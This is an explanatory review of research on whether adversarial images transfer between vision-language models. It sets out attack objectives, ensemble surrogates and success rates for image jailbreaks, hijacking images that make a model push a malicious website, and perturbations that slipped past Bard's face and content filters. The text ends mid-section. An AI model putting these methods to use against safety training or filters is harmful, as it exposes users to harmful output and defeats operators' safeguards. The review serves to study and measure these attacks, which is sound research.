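# Do adversarial images transfer between multimodal models? The evidence and why it conflicts

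## What it means for an adversarial image to transfer

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it or misbehaves. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. The image *transfers* if it also works on a model that was not used to make it. Companies that sell access to the leading AI models mostly keep the internals private, so outsiders cannot compute an attack on those models directly. They can instead compute one on a freely downloadable model and send the resulting image to the private model, but this works only if the image transfers.

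Computer scientists have studied transfer between image classifiers since 2013. Since 2022 they have also studied it in multimodal models, which handle images and text together, especially vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and produce text. The VLM results conflict, with reported success rates ranging from almost zero to above 90%. This is partly because researchers use the same terms for different experiments, so this section begins by defining them.

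### The basic terms

A classifier is a model that gives an image one label from a fixed list. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a tiny, carefully chosen change can make a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly, and named the altered image an adversarial example. If x is the original image and δ (delta) is the change, or perturbation, the adversarial example is x + δ. The choice of δ matters far more than its size. In tests on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, the classifier still got about half the digits right after the researchers added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. It got none right when the changes were adversarial, though these were only about a sixteenth as strong as the noise.

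Attackers usually work within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 16/255. A pixel in the cat's fur with a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Every other pixel can also rise or fall by up to 16, independently of the rest.

To choose δ well, the attacker needs the model's gradient, which shows for every pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the model's error. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute the gradient from them. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit inputs and look at outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes δ for the cat using the gradient of a surrogate model, whose weights are known, and then submits the finished picture to a victim model, which was not used to make it.

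An untargeted attack on the cat image succeeds if the victim gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the specific answer the attacker chose beforehand, such as "fire engine". With a VLM, that answer can be a whole sentence. An image jailbreak is an image optimized to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, usually by targeting a compliant reply.

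So far, δ has been specific to one photograph. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) described single perturbations that cause errors on most natural images, so the same δ works on the cat, a dog and a bridge. The paper called these perturbations universal and reported that they also generalize well across networks. In VLM research, "universal" often means instead that one image works across many text prompts. The doctored cat image must then work whether the user asks what animal this is or asks for a poem about it.

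Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials that count as successes, and even classifier studies differ on what counts. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts every adversarial image that the victim labels wrongly. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a fooling rate, which is the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. If an attacker alters 1,000 cat images, 500 of them fool the surrogate, and 200 of those 500 (and no others) fool the victim, the ASR is 20% and the fooling rate is 40%. Neither formula subtracts the baseline rate, which is the share of ordinary images that the victim mislabels. If a victim mislabels 15% of unaltered cat photographs, the ASR would be 15% even if the alterations had no effect,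 unless the experimenter removes those photographs first.

Robust transfer means transfer that holds across many unseen victim models, prompts and ways of processing the image. An altered image of a cat that fools one other model has transferred, but this falls far short of robust transfer. How many models and prompts would be enough is partly a statistical question.

### Three kinds of multimodal model

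A multimodal model has more places to attack than a classifier. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a common design in which an encoder turns each input into vectors, a fusion step combines the vectors, and a decoder produces the output. The models in the transfer literature implement this design in three ways.

Image-text matching models score how well an image and a caption match, and they don't generate text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and training moves the vector of a photograph closer to the vector of its caption. Given the cat image, CLIP can pick "a photo of a cat" from a list of captions because the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. ALBEF, a Salesforce model from the same year, adds a network in which the text representation attends to parts of the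 image before the model predicts whether the two match. An attack on either model succeeds when the model matches the cat image to the wrong caption, or the caption to the wrong image.

The VLMs in most of the jailbreak studies combine a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. LLaVA is the standard example. The encoder, often taken from CLIP, turns the image into a few hundred vectors. The projector, a small network, maps these into the language model's input space, where they join the vectors for the words of the prompt. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The encoder is usually already trained when it is added to the VLM, and Jain and colleagues point out that it can keep its existing weaknesses. Perturbations made for an ordinary image classifier can cause errors in the encoder's output, which then affect the projector and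 the language model.

Early-fusion models have no separate encoder and projector. Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, cuts the picture into small regions and replaces each with a token, the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. One network then processes these tokens in the same stream as the words. This rounding step is awkward for an attacker because a faint change to a region either leaves its token the same or flips it to another, and the usual gradient does not pass through that jump without some approximation.

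### The two attack objectives

Most attacks on VLMs solve one of two optimization problems. An encoder attack works on the vision encoder E alone:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(E(x+\delta),\, v\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here v is a vector the attacker chooses, such as the encoder's vector for a photograph of a fire engine or, if the encoder comes from a matching model, for the words "a fire engine". Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The condition on the right keeps every pixel change within ε. The untargeted version moves the cat's vector away from its original position by minimizing its similarity to E(x).

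An end-to-end attack works on the whole VLM:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p_\theta\big(t \mid x+\delta,\, q\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

In this line, q is the user's prompt, t is the text the attacker wants, and θ is the VLM's weights. The model produces text token by token, so the negative log probability of t is a sum with one term per token, each of which depends on the tokens before it. If t has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, t has a probability of about 3%. To get a long exact sentence from the model, the attacker therefore has to bring the probability of every token close to 1. For a universal image, the attacker adds up the negative log probability over many prompts.

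Both attacks usually use the same solver, which takes a small step along the gradient, clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget, and repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. An encoder attack needs only the encoder. It places the cat near "fire engine" in vector space but doesn't directly control what a language model will write about the image. An end-to-end attack controls the text, at least on the surrogate, but it fits δ to one particular combination of encoder, projector and language model.

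### What the classifier record led people to expect

The first transfer measurements were on MNIST. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six small models and fed them to the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. The paper also reports each model's error rate on undistorted digits, which shows that not all of these errors reflect transfer. One heavily constrained linear classifier got 21.1% of the digits made for a two-layer network wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the undistorted digits wrong.

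They then trained two identical networks on separate halves of the data. Adversarial digits made for one network transferred to the other, but the effect depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. With an average perturbation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), the second network's error rose only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they increased the average to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength still caused under 3%.

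Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial images transfer because neural networks behave much like linear models. In a linear model with weights w, adding δ to the input shifts the output by w·δ. The largest shift within the budget comes from moving each pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, that shift is εmn. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so changing each by a single brightness step (ε = 1/255), which is invisible, moves the output by about 590m. They argued that neural networks are linear enough for small changes to add up in this way, and that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that fools one tends to fool another. In support, they tested a simple linear classifier on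 adversarial digits made for a deep network. When both models erred, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when a strongly non-linear model replaced the linear one. They conceded that the hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) presented evidence that transfer is a practical danger, testing it between different kinds of model, again on MNIST. Decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the digits made for other kinds of model, while a deep network misclassified between 0.8% and 38%. The researchers also trained a surrogate from only 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and the resulting images fooled the two services 96% and 89% of the time. Those two rates are weaker evidence of practical danger than they appear, because the researchers had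 supplied the hosted classifiers' training data.

The finding that matters most for VLMs is that untargeted images often transfer between networks, but targeted images almost never carry their label across. It comes from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which moved to ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories. The study used five networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, which removes the baseline problem. Untargeted images made on one network by direct optimization misled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted images made another network give the attacker's chosen label between 0% and 4% of the time.

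As a remedy, Liu and colleagues used an ensemble, attacking several surrogates at once with one image. With four networks in the ensemble, the fifth gave the attacker's chosen label between 11% and 46% of the time. They also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged subjectively that Clarifai returned a label close to the target for 18% of the ensemble images, compared with 2% of images made on a single network.

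The distortions in this study were large. The targeted ensemble images differed from the originals by about 30 brightness steps on average (as a root mean square), while a budget of 16/255 would cap that figure at 16. The geometry also fits poorly with the linear explanation. The gradients of the five networks were almost at right angles to one another, so the networks did not simply share one damaging direction. Yet when the researchers mapped the region around one photograph, the boundaries where each network stopped giving the right label lined up closely. That could help explain why images that fool one network also make others give a wrong label, but not the one the attacker chose.

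Classifier attacks have improved a great deal since then. Wang and colleagues reran more than a hundred of them under one protocol, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives four of their results for images made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
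|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, untargeted | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten gradient steps, untargeted | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| OPS, a recent untargeted method | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| L2T, used as a targeted attack | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% |

In the first two rows, ten steps easily beat one step on the surrogate but lose to it on both victims. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits quirks only the surrogate has. A near-perfect score on the surrogate is therefore poor evidence about any other model. The later methods try to reduce overfitting, for example by computing the gradient over many randomly transformed copies of the picture or, in the case of OPS, by also perturbing the surrogate. They work remarkably well on ordinary classifiers, but targeted attacks still lag and mostly fail against defended models. L2T, the strongest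 on average of nine image-transforming attacks in the targeted comparison, produced its target label 0.2% of the time on a classifier trained to resist adversarial images.

### Text jailbreaks

A second reason to expect transfer came from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG. This method uses gradients to search for a string of odd-looking tokens that makes a language model comply with a harmful request when added to the request. The strings transferred to other language models, including closed commercial ones. Strings made using only Vicuna-7B, a small open model, nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, and some worked on models that split text into tokens quite differently.

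The measured transfer rate of the adversarial strings depends on how successes are counted. The paper gives one figure that averages over all the strings and another that counts a success if at least one string works. The second can never be lower than the first, and with enough strings it can be far higher. It measures the success of an attacker who can keep trying, which is realistic, but it is little help in judging whether a given string transfers.

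*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported weaker results with the same method. GCG strings worked well on Vicuna-7B, the model used for the search, but lost much of their effect on other models, and the paper concluded that GCG is not strongly transferable. Both papers used Vicuna-7B as a surrogate, so the choice of victim models and the way successes were counted are plausible reasons for the gap, though neither paper tests this directly.

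A text attack has to swap whole tokens, while an image attack can adjust 150,000 pixel values smoothly along a gradient. That extra freedom gives the optimizer more room to overfit its surrogate, as in the ten-step attack on ResNet-50. It also made images look like an easier route than text, so if awkward strings of tokens could transfer between language models, it was reasonable to guess that images would transfer at least as well.

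## Early studies that found transfer between multimodal models

Researchers had been altering images to mislead older captioning and question-answering models since at least 2017. Studies of newer models, such as CLIP and MiniGPT-4, appeared between mid-2022 and the end of 2023, some before the GCG paper and some after it. Several reported that the images at least sometimes transferred to other models. But the size of the effect varies widely, and in the results on matching models, the altered image accounts for little of the effect.

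### Matching models

In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) introduced Co-Attack, which alters a picture and its caption together. They had noticed that changes computed separately can cancel out. In one example, ALBEF was used to classify whether a caption follows from a picture. Altering the picture alone flipped ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but the attack failed when they also altered the caption independently. Co-Attack therefore replaces one word of the caption first, then computes δ for the image using the new caption. Against CLIP, for example, δ moves the image's vector away from both its original position and the altered caption's vector.

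Their main test was retrieval, in which a model ranks captions by how well they match an image, or images by how well they match a caption. On the measure most favourable to the attacker, an attack succeeds if the right match loses first place. The attack used a budget of only 2/255 and ten gradient steps. On 1,000 test images from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, Co-Attack displaced the right caption from first place 70.6% of the time on ALBEF and 73.8% of the time on a version of CLIP. Both rates are white-box, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the altered pairs on any model other than the one attacked.

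Lu, Wang and colleagues ran that test in *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023). They used ALBEF; TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF but different training objectives; and two versions of CLIP, one with a vision transformer as its image encoder and the other with a convolutional network. When they reran Co-Attack on ALBEF, the altered pairs succeeded 77.2% of the time on ALBEF itself, 15.2% on TCL and about 24% on the two CLIPs.

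Around half of the failures had the same cause, according to Lu and colleagues. One photograph can have several correct captions, such as "a cat on a sofa" and "a pet having a nap". Co-Attack pushes the image away from one of them, and on the victim the image often ends up near another. Their own method, Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), pushes the image away from all of them at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{s} \cos\big(E(g_s(x+\delta)),\, T(c'_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

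Each c′ is a caption with one word replaced, T is the text encoder, and g resizes the image to scale s. SGA used about five captions per image and five image sizes, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original. The resizing has the same purpose as the transformed copies in classifier attacks. After finishing the image, SGA makes a final one-word change to the caption.

The table gives success rates for attacks made on ALBEF, again at 2/255 and again counting how often the right caption lost first place.

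| Attack made on ALBEF | What it alters | ALBEF itself | TCL | CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Image | 52.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| BERT-Attack | One word of the caption | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Co-Attack | Both | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| SGA | Both | 97.2% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 34.9% |

SGA triples Co-Attack's transfer to TCL, reaching a moderate 45.4%, although ALBEF and TCL are very similar models. The results on the two CLIP models are much less impressive. Replacing one word of the caption, without changing the image, already succeeds 29.3% of the time on the first CLIP and 32.7% on the second. SGA adds only four points to the first figure and two to the second, and Co-Attack does worse than the word swap alone. An appendix to *Set-level Guidance Attack* tests the image and text parts of Co-Attack separately and also shows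 that the image adds little to transfer. The image accounts for almost all of the attack's success on ALBEF, the surrogate, where it succeeds 75.5% of the time on its own, but it succeeds only 4.6% of the time on TCL, 7.2% on the first CLIP and 10.1% on the second.

A right caption losing first place is also a mild failure. When both halves of Co-Attack were transferred from ALBEF to TCL, the right caption dropped out of the top ten only 1.5% of the time. But the perturbation budget of 2/255 was an eighth of what later studies allowed, and the MNIST experiments had already shown that transfer can rise sharply with perturbation size. These numbers are a fair measure of attacks at that budget, but they probably underestimate what a larger one would do.

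Lu and colleagues reported that strong white-box attacks lose most of their effect on another model, and that adding techniques from the classifier literature does not solve the problem. Momentum, which smooths the gradient from one step to the next, raised Co-Attack's success rate on TCL from 15.2% to 25.4% but cut its rate on ALBEF from 77.2% to 64.9%. Transfer also depended on which model was the source and which was the target. SGA pairs made on the transformer version of CLIP succeeded 13.4% of the time on ALBEF, well under half the rate for pairs made on ALBEF and tested on that CLIP model.

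One of their smaller experiments gives the cleanest evidence about images, because it has no caption to alter. They gave adversarial images made on ALBEF to BLIP, a model that writes captions. BLIP's score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 133.3 on ordinary images to 125.5 with Co-Attack and 116.0 with SGA. SGA's 13% drop is modest, but it shows that an image made on a matching model can disturb a model that produces text, even at 2/255.

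### Targeted images against open VLMs

A more ambitious goal is to make a VLM give a description that the attacker has chosen. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, attempted this with CLIP and BLIP as surrogates and a budget of 8/255. They assigned each of their ImageNet photographs a random caption as its target. A photograph of an armchair might get the target "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911".

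They ran two versions of the encoder attack. In the first, v is the surrogate's vector for the target sentence. In the second, it is the surrogate's vector for an image that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced from that sentence. The victim models included MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two VLMs that use the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, and BLIP-2, which uses a smaller language model. They also included Img2Prompt, a module that turns an image into a prompt for a separate language model, and UniDiffuser, a diffusion model that can turn images into text and text into images.

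Zhao and colleagues asked each victim model "what is the content of this image?" and compared the answer with the target sentence. The score is the cosine similarity of the two texts, averaged over five CLIP text encoders. Even unrelated answers score above zero. Answers about ordinary photographs scored between 0.39 and 0.46, and the second column of the table gives these baseline scores.

| Victim | Ordinary image | v from the sentence | v from the generated picture | Generated picture, then queries |
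|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Only the third and fourth columns measure transfer. For the last column, the attacker queried the victim a hundred times per step and used its answers to estimate a gradient, which fitted the image to the victim. Img2Prompt's score reaches 0.791 with queries, one of the highest in the table, but on transfer alone it goes from 0.461 to 0.476.

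Transfer alone produced strong results on UniDiffuser and BLIP, but BLIP was also one of the study's surrogates, so its result is weaker evidence. The gains were moderate on MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, at about 0.1, and negligible on LLaVA, at 0.012. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the transfer attacks alone achieved "a high success rate", but these figures are average similarities, which don't show how often the attacks succeeded. A gain of 0.1 could mean that every answer moved slightly towards the target, or that a minority of images worked completely and the rest failed.

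On one CLIP surrogate, images aimed at the target sentence's vector reached a similarity of 0.570 to that sentence. Images aimed at the generated picture's vector reached only 0.302, close to the 0.313 of the generated picture itself. By CLIP's measure, the first attack therefore made a doctored photograph match the sentence far better than a picture of what the sentence describes. That effect mostly did not carry over to the other models, and the second attack's images transferred better to all six victims. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

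They also acknowledged that transfer attacks depend heavily on how similar the victim and surrogate models are. They listed as a limitation that they had fed image files straight into the models, whereas a robot or a car would photograph the altered object with a camera.

### Commercial chatbots

All the victim models so far were open. The most persuasive early evidence of practical danger came from *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots whose design and training data they did not know, including Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. Their attack was untargeted, so the task was easier than in the experiments on open VLMs, and the budget was twice as large, at 16/255.

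Dong and colleagues altered 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, pushing each image's vectors as far as possible from their original positions in an ensemble of three image encoders. One encoder came from an ordinary vision transformer, one from CLIP and one from BLIP-2. They then asked Bard to describe each altered image. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, for example by describing a panda's face as a woman's face. Invented details and mistakes about colour, background or the number of objects did not count.

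By this standard, the images fooled Bard 22% of the time, and Bard refused to describe another 5%. It made no such errors on the unaltered photographs and refused to describe one. With a baseline of zero, 22% is solid evidence of transfer, but the effect is moderate because the attack failed on most images. The sample was only 100 images, so from sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere between about 15% and 31%.

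They sent the same 100 images to three other chatbots:

| Chatbot | Wrong with ordinary images | Wrong with adversarial images | Refused adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 4% | 86% | 0% |

The attack's success rate ranged from 22% to 86% across the four chatbots, even though the images, budget and definition of success were identical. Some of the gap reflects how the chatbots handled suspicious images. Bing Chat refused 30 of the images because it detected noise in them, and it got 26 of the remaining 70 wrong, or 37%. GPT-4V refused none, and Dong and colleagues thought this was partly why its error rate was higher, since it gave a vague description where Bing Chat would decline. Only ERNIE Bot's 86% is plainly strong, and it doesn't represent the attack's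 transfer rate in general because ERNIE Bot was the most vulnerable of the four.

They also ran an end-to-end attack, using three open VLMs (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) as surrogates and looking for an image that made all of them produce a chosen sentence. This fooled Bard only 10% of the time, less than half as often as the encoder attack. They thought this might be because vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, and because Bard's language model was probably far larger than those in the surrogates. If so, an attack that targets only the vision encoder transfers better to other systems.

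In a smaller test on 20 images, using more surrogate encoders produced more successes against Bard: at most one with any single encoder, two or three with a pair, and four with all three. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern with ensembles of classifiers, but with so few images this result is only suggestive. Dong and colleagues then reworded the request, for instance asking Bard to summarize the visual content, and found that the images that had fooled it still did. This is evidence that the attacks transfer across different ways of asking for a description, but not that they transfer to questions about other things.

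The attackers also tried to get pictures past Bard's filters, which blocked faces and violent or sexual content. Using three public face detectors as surrogates, they got Bard to describe 4 of 100 high-resolution portraits at 16/255 and 7 at 32/255. On a set of much smaller photographs, the figures were 8 and 38. At 16/255, 36% of the violent or sexual pictures got past the filter. The paper does not report how many would have passed unaltered, so it is hard to say how much of the 36% is due to the attack.

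Dong and colleagues did not claim to have broken the chatbots' refusal training. They called image description a task that is "not very harmful in some sense" and left black-box attacks on alignment to future work. They tested Bard from 10 to 15 September 2023 and GPT-4V on 13 October, and reported the dates because they expected the models to change. Newer systems have since replaced all four chatbots, so the rates do not describe current systems, but the study is still a good example of how to report such an experiment.

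### Images that raise toxicity

Making a model misdescribe a panda is far from a jailbreak. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, which attacked three open VLMs end to end. They optimized an image for 5,000 gradient steps, with no accompanying prompt, to raise the probability of 66 derogatory sentences. They expected the image to shift the model's behaviour in general, not just make it repeat those sentences.

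The attack worked on MiniGPT-4. The researchers paired each image with 40 harmful instructions and read ten answers to each. MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the requests concerning violence or crime when shown an ordinary picture of a panda, and with 87% when shown the most effective adversarial image, though none of the 66 sentences gave instructions of that kind. The researchers also optimized a string of 32 text tokens for the same purpose, which took about twelve times as much computation. On a separate test of toxic language, the string produced toxic output 54.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for an image with no limit on its pixel changes. This supports the guess that attacking through images is easier than attacking through text, at least in the white-box setting. Qi and colleagues cautioned that better text searches might close the gap.

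The main transfer results use only the toxic-language test, which consists of 1,225 opening passages that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Google's Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored each continuation, and the table gives the share that showed at least one of six kinds of toxicity. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both used the language model Vicuna, while this version of LLaVA used LLaMA-2-Chat, which had undergone much heavier safety training.

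| Image made on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

Every image made on one model raised toxicity in the other two. Transfer between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share a language model and have similar vision encoders, was moderate, with increases of 23 points in one direction and 18 in the other. Images from those two models roughly doubled LLaVA's toxicity, but its baseline was so low that about four in five of its outputs were still non-toxic. LLaVA's safety training had not made it immune, since its toxicity reached 52.3% on an image made on LLaVA itself, but images made on the other models affected it much less.

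These figures are best cases. Qi and colleagues made four images on each surrogate, three with budgets of 16, 32 and 64 out of 255 and one with no limit, and they state that they reported only the strongest for each pair of models. A typical image would therefore do worse, and some of the transfer may come from perturbations too large to hide. The rates also rest on a handful of images tried with many prompts, whereas the Bard study tried 100 images with one main prompt. Testing many prompts can show that an image is universal in the VLM sense, but it is little evidence that the next image made by the same method would transfer.

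Continuing a toxic sentence is also different from complying with a harmful request, since a model can do the first and still refuse to give instructions for a crime. A tendency towards toxic language transferred between these models, but the table doesn't show whether the jailbreak did. Niu and colleagues claimed jailbreak transfer in 2024, and later authors have interpreted the early studies in opposite ways. *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (2023), a safety benchmark for VLMs, followed the training scripts of Qi and colleagues for its own image attack, so it is more an extension of their method than an independent check on it.

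## Studies that found little or no transfer

Qi and colleagues had shown that an image could make other VLMs more toxic, but not that a jailbreak would transfer. Four studies from September 2023 to October 2024 tested whether jailbreaks transfer, or something close to it, all with end-to-end attacks. The images usually worked on the models used to make them and almost never on others.

### Forcing an exact sentence

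Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, made images that control what a VLM writes, whatever the user asks. Most of their experiments were white-box, on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. With a budget of 16/255, one image got LLaVA to make a reasonable attempt at 92% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for an ordinary picture of the Eiffel Tower. Another made it answer 99% of 1,000 unrelated instructions with a fixed sentence directing the user to a malicious website.

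They tested transfer with the fixed sentence, not with the jailbreak. Images made on either LLaVA or BLIP-2 never produced the sentence on the other model. They then made one image against both LLaVA and InstructBLIP by adding the two models' losses. It produced the sentence 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but 0% on BLIP-2. They had tried several step sizes and starting images and reported the run with the lowest loss on BLIP-2, a choice that favoured transfer.

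An answer counted only if it matched the target sentence exactly, which concealed a small effect. During the optimization, BLIP-2's loss on that sentence fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that loss is the usual average per token, the typical probability of each correct token rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%. BLIP-2 would still almost never write the whole sentence, but the image had made it slightly more likely. Bailey and colleagues therefore thought a larger ensemble might succeed.

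They also considered their task different from that of the earlier transfer studies. Zhao, Dong and their colleagues had changed what a model recognized in a picture, while a hijacking image has to carry an instruction.

### Jailbreak images on five other models

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, tested whether jailbreak images transfer between VLMs. They collected 1,445 harmful questions and made images on the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 with two existing methods, VisualAdv (Qi and colleagues) and ImageHijacks (Bailey and colleagues). They then gave the questions and images to five other VLMs. They used Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognize harmful text, to judge the answers.

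The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful, for images with a budget of 32/255. The last column is for FigStep, which needs no surrogate because it writes the harmful request into the picture as visible text.

| Model | Question alone | VisualAdv | ImageHijacks | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (surrogate) | 9.7% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
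| Fuyu | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 34.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 14.5% |
| CogVLM | 7.0% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4V | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Both optimized images more than tripled the rate of harmful answers on the surrogate. On the five victim models, the rate rose by at most 2.7 points, and it fell slightly on LLaVA-1.5 and Fuyu. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and with no limit, and no image raised the rate on a victim model by more than 2.7 points.

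FigStep is a useful control. It raised the rate on all four open victim models by 8 to 26 points, so the optimized perturbations failed even though an image could jailbreak these models and Llama Guard could detect it. GPT-4V also resisted FigStep, so its zeros may reflect general resistance to these questions as much as a failure of transfer.

Text attacks transferred somewhat better on the same questions, although they were tested on language models without image input. An adversarial string generated with GCG on two small open models raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.9% to 24.5% on ChatGLM2-6B, and from 0.7% to 2.4% on GPT-4.

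One weakness of the study is that it used only one surrogate, and the images were only moderately effective even there. Another is that its baseline was the question with no picture, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the perturbation from the effect of attaching any picture. When Chen and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, Qwen-VL-Chat's success rate rose from 23% to between 41% and 43% with the 16/255 and 32/255 images, but the share of harmful answers stayed below 3%. The model used fewer refusal phrases with the images but did not give noticeably more harmful help. Attaching any picture might have had the same effect.

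These results do not contradict the toxicity transfer that Qi and colleagues found, because that test measured toxic continuations rather than harmful answers and used a different version of LLaVA.

### Forty models and ensembles of eight

The strongest evidence against transfer comes from *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, which Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues released in July 2024 and published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Two of the researchers, Luke Bailey and Scott Emmons, had also worked on *Image Hijacks*.

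They used more than 40 open VLMs, mainly from Prismatic, a suite of models that share training code but differ in vision encoder, language model and training data. They built 18 of these themselves by combining six language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, with three choices of vision encoder. In the earlier studies, a failed transfer could have come from any of the many differences between, say, LLaVA and BLIP-2. With Prismatic, they could check whether transfer improved when two models shared a vision encoder or a language model.

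Each attack produced a single image that was supposed to work with any harmful request. The researchers looked for the image x that solves

$$\min_{x}\; -\sum_{m \in S}\sum_{n} \log p_m\big(r_n \mid x,\, q_n\big)$$

Here S is the set of surrogates, which contained either one VLM or eight in the main experiments. Each q is a harmful request, and each r is the answer the attacker wants. This is the usual end-to-end attack, summed over many requests and surrogates, but with no perturbation budget, so the image could turn into any picture. The image was 512 by 512 pixels and started as either random noise or a photograph.

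The requests and answers came from three datasets. AdvBench supplied 416 training pairs, in which every answer begins with "Sure" and then restates the request. The researchers made the second dataset, also 416 pairs, by hand-editing Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke its models. For the third, Claude 3 Opus wrote requests on 51 harmful topics and Llama 3 wrote the answers, which gave about 48,000 pairs. Using several datasets was sensible because an image made with AdvBench alone might do little more than trigger its formulaic openings.

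The optimization ran for 50,000 steps, with eight pairs per step. For AdvBench, this means about 960 passes through the training data.

The researchers scored each image by giving it to a VLM with requests they had not used in the optimization. Claude 3 Opus then rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and also useful to someone with harmful aims). An answer that was nonsense, or that only avoided a refusal, would not get a high rating. They compared each finished image's score with the score of the image it started from, so the baseline includes a picture, unlike the baseline in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*. They had also tried two specialized classifiers as judges but dropped them because the classifications often disagreed with the researchers' own judgments.

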